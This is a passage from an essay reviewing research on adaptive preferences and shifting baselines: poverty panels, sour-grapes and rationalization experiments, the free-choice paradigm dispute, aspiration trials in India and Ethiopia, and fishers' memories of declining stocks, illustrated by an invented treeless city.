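One would expect both patterns if people adjust their standards to what they have. But people who think schooling is essential may stay at school longer, which would produce the same pattern without any adaptation. And a richer person may simply know more about what a comfortable life costs.

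The pattern was reversed for health. People who lived among many ill or disabled neighbours thought that a person needed *more* health to get by. Perhaps people who often see illness learn how much harm it does. If so, scarcity can make people more aware of some goods, at least while enough healthy people remain for comparison. It is less clear that people in a city without woods would learn how the lack harms them, since nobody there falls ill on a particular day because there are no trees.

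David Clark (2007) reviewed evidence of this kind in *Adaptation, Poverty and Well-Being*. He concluded that adaptation is not ubiquitous, and found some evidence that where it does occur, it takes a far less damaging form than philosophers have described. His review is a useful caution against assuming that poor people are generally content with their deprivation. But such studies can cover only goods that researchers think to ask about, which are mostly goods that poor people have also heard of. If people adapt more completely to the lack of goods that nobody thinks of, surveys will have missed that adaptation.

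### Asking people to write their own list

Some surveys try to avoid this problem by letting people name the goods themselves. In 2001, interviewers in South Africa asked 941 adults in a township, a small farming district and an isolated village near the Namibian border about the essentials of life. *Core Poverty, Vagueness and Adaptation* (Clark and Qizilbash, 2007) explains how David Clark and his colleagues designed the questions to avoid suggesting answers.

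The interviewers first asked an open question about the bare essentials a person needs to cope. They were not allowed to suggest answers, but they reminded people to include things they already had as well as things they lacked. They then read out a prepared list of goods, such as housing and education, and asked people whether each was essential. Clark and Qizilbash suggest that differences between the two sets of answers might reveal preferences that are ill-informed or adapted to circumstances.

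The reminder about things people already had corrects a fault in an earlier survey from 1993, which asked households what the government could do to help them most. Clark and Qizilbash point out that such a question produces a wish list. People leave out needs they have already met and anything they think is beyond the government's power. This could explain how a good gets left off a list. If planners had asked the grandmother's generation what they needed while the woods were still standing, people would have asked for better housing and clinics, because they already had woods.

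Clark and Qizilbash also had to decide how many people must mention a good before it counts. They treat it as a core part of the concept of poverty if there is little or no dissent, and as a possible part if even a small proportion of people name it. In the treeless city, the lower threshold would include woods only while a few old people still mentioned them.

After that, woods would come up only if somebody had put them on the prepared list. If hardly anyone named woods unprompted but most people called them essential when the interviewer asked about them, officials would have some reason to investigate. They would also have to allow for politeness, since many people will agree that almost anything pleasant is essential.

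### Following people into poverty

To find out whether people get used to a loss, researchers need to interview the same people for years. In Germany, interviewers for the Socio-Economic Panel have returned to the same households every year since 1984. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2014) uses the panel's records from 1985 to 2012, about 440,000 interviews with almost 54,000 people. This Clark is the economist Andrew Clark, not the David Clark of the South African studies.

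They counted a person as poor if her household's income, adjusted for its size, was below 60 percent of the national median. The measure of well-being was the answer to a single question at the end of each interview: how satisfied are you with your life, all things considered, on a scale from 0 to 10? Their basic equation was

wᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βCᵢₜ + θPᵢₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here w is the satisfaction of person i in year t, and α is that person's usual level. The term γ covers whatever moved everybody's answers in a given year. C stands for circumstances such as age, marriage and work, P for poverty, and ε for everything else. Because each person has her own α, the equation compares people with themselves, so a naturally cheerful person doesn't distort the result.

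People just below the poverty line were about 0.14 points less satisfied than when they were not poor. At half the poverty line, they were about 0.35 points less satisfied, roughly the same drop as after separating from a partner.

Clark and colleagues then divided poverty by how long it had lasted, from less than a year to five years or more. If people adapt, their satisfaction should recover as poverty continues. Among the 8,115 people whose first fall into poverty the researchers could date, satisfaction stayed roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points down throughout. The only exception was women who had been poor for at least five years, whose satisfaction recovered somewhat. This recovery occurred among those who were sixty or older when they became poor, and Clark and colleagues suspect a connection with widowhood.

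Clark and colleagues also checked several ways in which adaptation might be hidden. People's poverty might have deepened over time and cancelled out their getting used to it, but allowing for how poor they were made no difference. The most resilient people might have escaped early, leaving the unhappiest behind, but the pattern was just as flat among people who stayed poor for a long time.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people placidly accept whatever happens to them. But the people in the study, like the grandmother, had known something better. Clark and colleagues had to leave out anyone who was already poor when she joined the survey, because they couldn't tell how long she had been poor. That excluded the people Sen was writing about, who had been deprived for a long time.

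They had also become poor suddenly, with their real incomes falling by more than 40 percent on average, while most of the country around them was still comfortable. The felt-lack model implies that people notice a sudden loss but get used to it within a few years, which these Germans did not. Perhaps people's standards fall very slowly after a loss, or perhaps these Germans kept seeing what other people had, both among their neighbours and on television.

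### Gains, unemployment and disability

People seem to get used to gains much more readily. Andrew Clark's *Adaptation and the Easterlin Paradox* (2015) reviews research that began in Leiden, where economists asked people what income they would call "excellent", "sufficient" or "bad". Those who had earned more in the past gave higher figures. About 60 percent of the benefit of a rise in household income disappeared within roughly two years because people came to think they needed more.

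We can read this as a rate for the felt-lack model. If a standard closes 60 percent of a gap in two years, then 1 − e^(−2a) = 0.6, so a is about 0.46, more than twice the 0.2 used in the example of the city. But this rate applies to rising standards. Clark also mentions Burchardt's work on British data, which suggests that people adapt more to rises in income than to falls. This gives some support to the suspicion that reference levels fall more slowly than they rise, at least among people who once had the good.

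Unemployment is the clearest case of a loss that people don't get used to. Economists test for this much as they do with poverty, by comparing people's satisfaction in their second or third year without work with the same people's satisfaction in their first. Clark and colleagues report that, among those who remain unemployed, satisfaction does not depend on how long they have been out of work. In their own data, people who became poor through losing a job recovered more than others who became poor, probably because many of them found work again.

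Studies disagree about how much well-being people recover after becoming disabled. The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee followed people in Britain who became disabled and estimated in 2008 that they regained between 30 and 50 percent of the well-being they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was. The psychologist Richard Lucas, using British and German panel data, found lasting falls in satisfaction and little sign of recovery. Neither result contradicts Barnes, because both studied people who became disabled as adults and had to rearrange their lives. Someone who has always been disabled has not gone through that loss and may have built a good life from the start.

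The panels give no single rate of adaptation that applies to every good. A study of surgery patients shows that even for the same good, how much adaptation researchers find can depend on what they ask.

### Two groups who know both conditions

In a colostomy, a surgeon brings the end of the bowel through an opening in the belly so that waste passes into a bag. Some patients later have it reversed. In 2006, the psychologist Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people who had a colostomy with people who used to have one. The two groups were about equally happy, which might suggest that a colostomy does little harm once people are used to it.

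But Smith and colleagues also asked people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live the rest without a colostomy. Former patients would give up considerably more than current patients, and their answers resembled those of people who had never had a colostomy.

Current and former colostomy patients disagreed about how bad it was to have a colostomy, apparently because their situations differed when they were asked. Both groups had lived with and without one, so asking people who had known both conditions, as Mill would have done, did not settle the matter.

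Elster's strict test favours the former patients' view, because they had returned to their original condition and were very keen to avoid another colostomy. This suggests that the current patients had partly adapted. However, the former patients may have forgotten how well they coped. They were also different people from the current patients, and someone who expects a reversal within months has less reason to accept the bag than someone who will have it for life.

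The study gives reason to doubt that a general question about happiness will expose a missing good. Both groups answered that question similarly, although one would have given up a lot to avoid the other's condition. The question about giving up years of life did reveal a difference, but it named the colostomy. A researcher would already have to suspect that woods matter to ask the grandson how many months of life he would give up to live near one, and the grandson would be answering without ever having done so.

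### Dissatisfied, but with what?

Surveys often fail to separate whether people stay dissatisfied from whether they can say what they lack. The German panel is good evidence that people who fall into poverty stay dissatisfied, but it contains much less about which part of poverty troubles them. Two people could each rate their lives a 6, one because her flat is cold and the other because he is ashamed to invite friends home.

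The German interviewers also asked about satisfaction with health, work, housing and income. Clark and colleagues found no adaptation to poverty in any of these, and satisfaction with income, work and housing even seemed to decline gradually as poverty continued. These answers are more informative, but only because the questionnaire named the four subjects. Like any list, a questionnaire can leave out a good. The grandson could tell such an interviewer that he was unhappy with his housing without anyone discovering that he needed a wood.

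The equation would not reveal it either. If he has always lived without woods, the effect on him is constant and becomes part of α, his usual level of satisfaction. If the whole country lost its woods together, the effect would become part of γ, along with everything else that changed that year. Clark and colleagues could detect the harm of poverty because people moved in and out of it at different times. To detect the harm of losing woods in the same way, researchers would need people who lost them while others did not, and a record of who had woods nearby.

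If residents had good housing, health care and company but remained less satisfied than people with the same advantages in other cities, planners would still have reason to suspect that their list was incomplete. They might then stop making changes until they understood more, which is all that Neth's "chill optimization" requires.

A planner who sees that people are unhappy normally looks for the cause among the things she knows how to supply. She might decide that residents need more space at home and build larger flats on the last rough ground at the edge of the city. If people remained unhappy, she could conclude that the flats were still too small.

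## Experiments on giving up goods and learning to want them

The planner who built larger flats can't tell why people are still unhappy, because too many other things changed while she was building. An experimenter can change one thing for people picked at random and compare them with people for whom it stayed the same. Psychologists have used this method to test whether people, like Aesop's fox, think less of what they can't have. Economists have used it in Indian and Ethiopian villages to test whether people who expect little can come to want more.

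### Failing a practice test

Pedersen's *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (2020) summarizes six experiments by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In most of them, people did a practice round of a cognitive test and got a made-up result. According to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, the researchers told half of them that they had scored in the bottom 20 percent and the other half that they had scored in the top 20 percent. Everyone then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy they would be to reach the top 10 percent on the real test.

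People who had supposedly failed the test expected to enjoy a top score less than the others did, and they said the test had little to do with who they were or how their lives would go. When the researchers then gave everybody a top score, the two groups were equally happy, and those who had supposedly failed were much happier than they had predicted. The main exceptions were people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them.

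In these experiments, people stopped playing down a good as soon as they had it. That fits Breakey's suggestion that people drop their dislike of a thing once it becomes available. It also means that giving people a good is a better test of how much they would enjoy it than asking them. If the planners asked the grandmother's brother how happy he would be to have the woods back, he would probably guess too low, but he might enjoy them as much as ever if somebody replanted them.

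The predictions may have been low because someone who has just landed in the bottom fifth finds it hard to picture herself in the top tenth, and people tend to give bland answers about things they can't picture. Sjåstad and colleagues think the participants were protecting themselves, and cite how they dismissed the test. Either way, the participants went without success for only a few minutes.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

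Unlike the test-takers, who thought they had failed, the residents of the treeless city were living with a decision that planners had made about the woods. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) studied cases like the residents' in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*. In the week before the American presidential election of 2000, they gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and the Stanford campus. It opened with a forecast from a group of experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within 1 percent. The forecast's five versions ranged from a 51 to 43 win for Al Gore to a 51 to 43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

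Republicans liked Bush more when he seemed more likely to win. They also liked Gore more when he seemed more likely to win, a reaction that Kay and colleagues call a "sweet lemon". Democrats liked Gore less as his chances fell, but the increase in their liking for Bush as his chances rose was not quite statistically significant. People with no party showed neither pattern.

A forecast also tells people what other voters think, so they may have adopted the majority's view. The second study therefore used a decision that officials would make. Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20, 50 or 80 percent. Each student read about either an increase or a decrease, which was either large or small. Students minded a large increase less when it was more likely, and wanted a large cut less when it was less likely. When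 the change was small, its likelihood made no difference.

Each student read only one version, so Kay and colleagues inferred changes in opinion from differences between groups rather than observing them in individuals. In a separate check with 183 students, the outcome seemed almost as likely in the 20 percent version as in the 50 percent version (4.3 and 4.6 on a nine-point scale), and more likely in the 80 percent version (6.0). The paper gives no standardized effect sizes, and a few of its printed statistics don't match the p-values beside them. The general pattern is plausible and appeared in two quite different settings, but these results aren't a sound basis for estimating how far people's wants move.

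### The week a ban begins

*Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), by the psychologist Kristin Laurin, reports three field studies of how people respond when an unwelcome change takes effect. The first surveyed people in San Francisco about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, people who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began viewed it more favorably than those who answered on the Tuesday before.

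In the third study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, and again shortly before and after his inauguration. They viewed him more favourably once he was in office, even if they thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* adds that this happened whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him. The presidency also felt more real after the inauguration, which seemed to explain the shift.

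The second study matters more for omitted goods because it concerned memory. Ontario was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and Laurin asked 248 smokers how much of their smoking they did in such places. Some answered a second survey just before the ban and gave about the same figures. Others answered after the ban began and reported that they had smoked there less than they first said, so by their new account the ban had taken little from them.

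They may just not have wanted to admit to something that had become illegal. But if their memories did change, this is a serious problem for deliberative revision, because discussion about a lost good depends on people who remember it. The old people of the treeless city might sincerely report that they had never gone to the woods much, so a diary written before the trees were felled would be better evidence than their testimony.

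These changes took days, whereas in the felt-lack model people's standards moved by about a fifth of the gap in a year. They also seem to conflict with the German panel, where people who became poor were still less satisfied after several years. The two findings are compatible if people can think better of a policy without feeling better about their lives. A smoker may decide that the ban is reasonable and still miss his cigarette on the patio. Planners who surveyed opinions of their policy would then find approval among people who still felt the loss.

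### When people want a thing more because they may lose it

People sometimes want something more when they are told they can't have it, which psychologists call reactance. In a 1966 study, Jack Brehm and colleagues told people choosing a free record that they couldn't have one of the records on offer, and they came to want that one more. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) tried to work out when people respond to a restriction this way and when they play down what they can't have, like the fox.

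In one experiment, 76 students read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had definitely decided to lower the limits, and a third read that it would lower them if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the change was certain were more favourable to lower limits, and those who thought it merely probable were less favourable. Both effects appeared only among frequent drivers and were about equal in size (standardized coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40).

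A second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. When the ban was certain, people said using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. When there was even a small chance that officials would vote it down, they said it mattered more. A ban in India did not change how much it mattered to them.

This is encouraging for deliberative revision. If residents believe that they can still amend the list, they should value a threatened good more and say so. Sen's refusal to treat any list as final might then be useful in practice as well as philosophically sound. But Laurin and colleagues suspect that how final people perceive a restriction to be matters much more than how final it really is. If nobody has used an amendment procedure for thirty years, residents may think the list is as permanent as it would be without one. And even if they vote to restore a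 wood that builders have cleared, it will take several decades to grow back.

There are probably things that people would never rationalize. Laurin and colleagues imagine the American government announcing that the state will arrange all marriages, and doubt that anyone would come to approve of it just because it was certain. They didn't test anything so drastic, so their results can't show where the limit is.

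### The free-choice dispute

Much of the older evidence that people talk themselves out of wanting things comes from a method that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956 and dozens of later experiments have copied. People rate or rank a set of objects, choose between two that they liked about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the object they chose higher than before and the one they turned down lower. Psychologists called this the spreading of alternatives and took it as evidence of cognitive dissonance. They reasoned that a person who gives up something she likes feels uneasy, and relieves the unease by liking it less.

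Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that the method would show spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a hundred people each give prints A and B a 5 out of 10. These ratings are rough. Fifty of the people really prefer A and would rate it 6 and B 4 if they were more accurate, and the other fifty would rate A 4 and B 6. Each person then chooses the print she really prefers. If her second ratings are accurate, she will give her chosen print a 6 and the other a 4, so her ratings will spread by two points even though her preferences haven't changed.

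The same point can be put in symbols. Let C₁ and R₁ be a person's first ratings of the print she chooses and the print she rejects, and C₂ and R₂ her second ratings. The spread is

S = (C₂ − C₁) + (R₁ − R₂).

If her real liking for the two prints is c and r throughout, and her second ratings are right on average, the spread she can be expected to show is

(c − r) − (C₁ − R₁).

When the two prints start out equal, the last bracket is zero and only c − r remains. This difference is positive on average as long as people tend to choose what they like.

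The argument also undermines an experiment by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom with monkeys and small children. They offered each monkey or child a choice between A and B, then a choice between the rejected option and a third, C. If A was the first choice, B tended to lose again, apparently because rejecting it had made it less attractive. But someone who prefers A to B must rank the three options ABC, ACB or CAB, and C comes before B in two of these orders. We should therefore expect C to win about two times in three even if rejecting B has no effect.

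Chen and Risen tested their objection by varying when people chose. Eighty students in Chicago ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between the prints they had initially ranked seventh and ninth before the second ranking, and half chose after it. The two prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group and by 1.75 places in the second, although the second group had not yet made the choice that was supposed to cause the movement. The difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

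In a second experiment, a hundred students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places among those who chose first and 0.94 among those who chose later. The traditional method would have attributed all 1.94 places to dissonance, although nearly half of that was an artefact. The remaining difference of one place was only marginally significant (p = .06), but it wasn't negligible. It was about 0.38 standard deviations, based on the variation in scores that Chen and Risen report.

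Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, although a narrower version holds. The formula above shows how an exception could arise. If a woman first rates two prints 7 and 5, really likes them at 6.5 and 5.5, and chooses the first, her expected spread is 1 − 2 = −1, so her ratings should move closer together. The old experiments are still in doubt, however, because Chen and Risen also demonstrated the artefact in their laboratory.

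Other psychologists then corrected the method. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, participants chose blind between holiday destinations, so that what they already liked couldn't guide the choice, and their ratings still changed afterwards. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all of which had dealt with the artefact in some way, and found no sign that journals had published only studies that found an effect. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), close to what Chen and Risen found in their second experiment. If 0.40 is accurate, the average person who has just chosen shifts more than about two thirds of comparable people who haven't.

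So making a choice probably does change what people like, but less than psychologists believed for fifty years. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, looked for the effect where real money was at stake and found none. They first had people choose between a lottery and an alternative that was, at random, either plainly better or plainly worse. This let them control whether people took the lottery without deceiving anyone. They then offered the same lottery against a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Among the 586 people whose choices they analysed, those who had taken the original lotteries picked them again 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had turned them down picked them 6.02 times.

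These results needn't conflict. Dissonance theory predicts a change only when people give something up, and no one feels uneasy about turning down a lottery that pays less for the same odds. The value of an art print is also less definite than that of a 32 percent chance of £4.70, so people have more room to revise their opinion of it. Woods are much more like prints than like lotteries in this respect.

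For the treeless city, however, it matters most who makes the choice. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people rated holiday destinations, chose between similar ones, and rated them again three years later. They still favoured the destinations they had chosen themselves, but not those a computer had told them to pick. The grandson didn't choose flats over woods, and neither did most of his neighbours. The free-choice experiments would be a better guide to a city whose residents had voted to fell the trees, because those residents would have a decision to justify to themselves.

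Dissonance as an explanation has had other trouble. In a second classic method, people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that they will come to agree with the essay more if they feel free to refuse than if they feel they must write it. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, led a large test of this prediction in laboratories in many countries, and the prediction failed. Sleegers (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, stresses that they tested one method and did not refute the theory. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalyses the same data and finds that the change in people's attitudes did depend on how much choice they felt they had, whatever the experimenters had told them. This evidence is weaker, because people who felt free may have differed from the rest in other ways.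 Elster used dissonance to explain the fox, and his description of the fox may well be right even if the explanation needs revision.

### A window, a screen and a wall

All these experiments measure a want by asking people to rate or choose something. In a study published in 2008, the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues also used a measure that people can't easily adjust to suit their opinions. They brought 90 people one at a time into an office at the University of Washington and gave them mildly stressful tasks. Thirty sat at a desk facing a glass window with a view of trees and a fountain. Another 30 faced a large plasma screen that covered the window and showed a live, high-definition picture of nearly the same view. The last 30 faced a blank wall.

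After the stress, people's heart rates fell faster if they had the real window than if they had the wall, but no faster with the screen than with the wall. People looked at the screen about as often as others looked out of the window, but for less time. The longer people looked out of the window, the faster their heart rates tended to fall, but this was not true of the screen.

Kahn and some of the same colleagues also put screens like this in the windowless offices of seven university employees for sixteen weeks. The employees liked them and said they felt better and more in touch with the outdoors. If the planners of the treeless city put such a screen in every flat, residents might praise the screens too, even if a doctor measuring their heart rates found that something was missing.

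This is the best hint so far that researchers could detect a loss without waiting for anyone to complain. They would compare people who have a good with people who have a substitute for it. They would measure recovery from stress, or perhaps sleep, instead of opinions, because the grandson's heart can respond to a real tree even if he has never wanted one.

But the evidence is thin for such a broad conclusion. The groups were small, and finding no difference between the screen and the wall doesn't prove that there is none. The stress was mild and the sessions were short. All the participants had presumably grown up with windows, so people raised with screens might respond differently. The seven office workers may also have benefited from their screens in ways a heart monitor wouldn't detect.

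Heart rate is also limited because it matters to planners mainly as a sign of health, which is already on the list. If woods are good for people in themselves, some of that good may not affect heart rate. A monitor would detect the loss of woods only to the extent that it made people ill or tense. If doctors found a pill that slowed the heart just as well, planners could take woods off the list again. Kahn and colleagues also measured the right thing because they already suspected that a view of trees was worth having. In a city without trees, they would have had no such view to test.

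### Women in charge of the village

One way to get a good back on the list is to show that people miss it or that their bodies suffer without it. Another is to make people want it. The strongest evidence that this is possible comes from a policy in West Bengal. Since the 1990s, Indian law has reserved a third of village council leader posts for women. Officials in West Bengal picked the villages at random, so the economist Lori Beaman and colleagues could treat the policy as an experiment. In 2012 they reported a survey of 8,453 adolescents aged 11 to 15, and their parents, in 495 villages.

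In Indian villages that had never reserved the council leader's post for a woman, parents hoped for more education and better careers for their sons than for their daughters. In villages that had reserved the post for two elections in a row, this gap was 25 percent smaller among parents and 32 percent smaller among the adolescents themselves. Girls there had also caught up with boys in schooling, and they spent less time on housework. Young women's chances of finding work had not improved, so Beaman and colleagues think the example of a woman in charge raised people's hopes.

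These people had grown up expecting little for girls, and the change took years, so they are much more like the grandson than Stanford students thinking about tuition fees. The people who designed the policy wanted women on village councils. They weren't trying to keep girls in school, and the ambitions for girls were a side effect. This suggests that a planner might revive a want without identifying it, simply by giving some power to more kinds of people.

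However, every family in those villages already knew what schooling was and wanted it for their sons, so they had to extend an existing want to their daughters. If a woman from a forested country became mayor of the treeless city, the grandson would learn from her example that foreigners can be mayors, but he would not learn to want trees.

### Four short films

The documentary trial in rural Ethiopia came closer to showing people a life they had not considered. Tanguy Bernard, Stefan Dercon, Kate Orkin and Alemayehu Seyoum Taffesse, who first reported the work in 2014, made four films, each about fifteen minutes long, about people from similar communities who had done well in farming or small business. The researchers chose households at random in 64 villages in a remote, poor district. Some people saw the documentaries, others saw ordinary Ethiopian television entertainment, and a third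 group saw nothing. The television group helps separate the effect of the documentaries from the effect of the outing, because going to watch a film is a treat in such a village and might improve people's mood whatever the film is about.

Six months later, people who had watched the hour of documentaries had higher aspirations, and the other two groups had not changed. The viewers also saved more, and more of their children were at school.

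The effects were larger, though, among people whose aspirations had been higher to begin with, which is discouraging for efforts to reach people who have adapted completely. The researchers also measured aspirations only for income, wealth, social standing and children's education. If the video had made a viewer want something else, such as music, the questionnaire would have missed it.

### Whether the lake froze

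Films and leaders give people something new to want, but Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to make people notice a slow loss. Most of us register a warming climate as slightly milder winters, and a study of social media posts about the weather found that people seem to stop remarking on unusual temperatures within a few years. Liu and colleagues showed one group a graph of a town's winter temperatures over several decades, and another group a record of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. Both records reflected the same warming.

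People who saw the record of the lake judged the effect of climate change to be greater. Across experiments with 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). Follow-up work with another 398 people indicated that this was because those who looked at the yes-or-no record tended to see a sudden break, as if the lake had stopped freezing at a particular time, although the underlying trend was gradual.

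This bears on the felt-lack model, in which a loss of 2 units a year never produced a complaint. Suppose the city recorded whether each child could walk to a wood, and in one district the record changed from yes to no. If people there reacted as they would to losing all 100 units at once, their felt lack would start at 100 and take about six years to fall below the level at which they complain. A review held every five years would then have a good chance of picking up their complaints. The assumption is generous, because people may react less strongly to a line in a municipal report than to seeing a wood bulldozed.

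Participants in these experiments were asked only how large an effect they saw, not what they wanted. It is also a little uncomfortable to rely on an impression of suddenness that the underlying trend doesn't support, even when every entry in the record is true. A worse problem is practical, because people start a record of something only if they care about it or at least use it. People in northern towns wrote down when their lakes froze because they skated and fished on them. Officials working from a list have no reason to record what isn't on it.

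### Talking it over

In Khader's method, an aid worker who suspects that a woman's preferences are adaptive talks with her before trying to change them. The worker asks about the woman's life and her reasons, in case the suspicion is mistaken. They then discuss, usually with others in the woman's position, whether something is keeping her from flourishing and what might be done about it. The woman can reject the diagnosis, and she has a say in any remedy.

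Conradie's project in Cape Town, where women discussed their hopes together and tried to realise them, took a similar approach. But neither Khader's cases nor Conradie's project was a controlled trial, and women who join such a project may have been about to act anyway.

One advantage of conversation over a film with a fixed script is that people can bring up a good the organiser never thought of, as the Scandinavians did in Nussbaum's project. But the organiser usually picks the subject, as organisers did when they raised clean water in the Andhra Pradesh villages.

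### From an hour to a lifetime

Experiments in which a few minutes of failure made people value a goal less don't show that sixty years without woods would do far more, because they concern people who already cared. Voters with no party didn't change their opinion of a candidate who looked likely to win, and small changes in fees and speed limits didn't shift the opinions of people they hardly affected. The grandson has never wanted woods, so he has no desire to talk himself out of. His indifference, if that is what it is, must have another cause, and we can learn almost nothing about it from sour-grapes experiments.

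The experiments tell us more about his great-uncle, the brother who missed the woods for a year or two and now remembers mud and midges. Even in his case, we can't estimate the long-term effect by multiplying a small effect by the number of years. Laurin measured attitudes within days of a change, and those attitudes might have drifted back within months. The three-year result for holiday destinations shows that some shifts last, but not that they grow.

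No experimenter will, or should, raise children without some good to see whether they miss it, so the village studies are about as close as controlled evidence can get to lifelong habituation. They suggest that habituated people can learn to want more within a few years when somebody shows them an example, which in these studies was a neighbour who had prospered or a woman running the council. In both cases, the people who saw the example already knew what money and school were.

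Researchers could design a trial that depended less on knowing in advance what was missing. Each year the city might pick a few hundred households by lottery and give them something the city lacks but that is known from other places or old books. One group could use a cottage beside a wood, and another could join a choir. Nobody would tell the households what these things were supposed to do for them. After a year, the researchers would ask open questions about what had changed and see who fought to keep what they had been given.

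Because of the endowment effect, some people would fight to keep almost anything, so another group should get something that hardly anyone thinks is important, such as lessons in whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" upside down. If people were no keener to keep the cottage than the lessons, the planners would have some reason to think that woods weren't much of a loss. They would need to run the trial for more than a year before relying on it, because people who had grown up without woods might be slow to learn to enjoy them. They would also need a catalogue of things to try, which could include woods only if somebody had kept the books that described them.

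## Records of how communities forget what they had

The treeless city is invented, but fishing villages and farming counties have lost real things over several generations, and researchers have asked people there what they remember. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly wrote a short essay about a habit in his own profession. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural state and measured losses from there. The next generation did the same with a smaller stock. Pauly called this the "shifting baseline syndrome". A shifting baseline is a reference level that follows a decline, so a poorer state comes to be taken as normal.

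Pauly (2016), in *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, showed an audience in New Zealand photographs of trophy fish at Key West in Florida, taken in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The fish get smaller, but his caption describes the anglers of the 1980s as "still happy and proud". People on a fishing trip usually smile for the camera, though, so we can't infer from their smiles how big they thought the fish used to be.

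### What a study has to show

A community can lose track of a decline in two ways. People who lived through it may forget what things were like before, which the ecologist Sarah Papworth and colleagues call personal amnesia. Or they may remember but die without passing it on, so their grandchildren take the poorer state as normal. This is called generational amnesia, an idea first applied to children in cities by the psychologist Peter Kahn, who later ran the window experiment. Kahn (2026) holds in *Environmental Generational Amnesia* that each generation bases its idea of a normal natural world on what it encountered in childhood.

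In the felt-lack model, personal amnesia corresponds to a fall in one person's reference level, and generational amnesia to the turnover of the population. If a city has only generational amnesia, some residents will remember the woods for decades after they are gone. If people also forget within their own lives, there may be no one who remembers the woods even while everyone who played in them is still alive.

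Papworth and colleagues (2009) set out what a study must show to demonstrate shifting baseline syndrome, and Jones (2021), in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, uses their criteria to judge later research. The environment must have changed, researchers must have a measurement of the change that doesn't depend on memory, and people's beliefs must be wrong in one of two ways. In generational amnesia, everyone describes the present correctly, but young or inexperienced people underestimate the change. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change believe that nothing has changed.

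Without independent data, a disagreement between old and young proves little, since the old may be mistaken. A retired fisher may remember one extraordinary catch and forget a hundred poor ones. Jones finds that many studies claiming to have found shifting baselines never compare people's answers directly with such data.

### Fishers and birdwatchers

The best-known survey comes from the Gulf of California in Mexico, where fish populations had fallen steeply over about sixty years. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published it in 2005, after questioning 108 fishers from three generations. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the young ones did. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although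 people who had caught them were still living.

Jones doesn't accept this survey as proof of the syndrome, because it relies on the assumption that each age group's answers reflect what that group experienced. Also, someone who has fished for forty years has had many more chances of an exceptional day than someone who has fished for five, so their best days would differ somewhat even if the sea had never changed. This may account for part of the 25-fold difference, but it could hardly account for all of it.

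Mongabay's *Shifting baselines in Cabo Verde after 50 years of declining fish stocks* (2024) describes a "staggering decline" in fish stocks around the island of Maio since the 1970s, which young fishers and fishmongers do not fully recognise. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73 percent of the older beach seine fishermen considered one species of shark overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. The beginners' belief may discourage complaints more than plain ignorance would, because it explains the shark's absence without suggesting that anything needs to be put right.

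Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, asked 330 people online about ten species of British bird, as they were at the time of the survey and as they had been when each person was eighteen, and compared the answers with national bird counts. Older people's answers about the past agreed better with the counts than younger people's did. Some of the changes were very large. For example, Fisher (2021) reports for the BBC that the number of starlings in England fell by 87 percent between 1967 and 2015.

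This is better evidence than the Mexican survey's, but being born later doesn't seem to fully explain why the young did worse. A twenty-five-year-old had to think back only seven years, while a seventy-year-old had to think back more than fifty. If the younger person still did worse, they may have paid less attention to birds to begin with. In an earlier study of a Yorkshire village, Papworth and colleagues found both kinds of forgetting. Younger residents were less aware of how the local birds had changed over twenty years, and some residents who thought nothing had changed named today's common birds as the common birds of the past.

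### Fishers who had not forgotten

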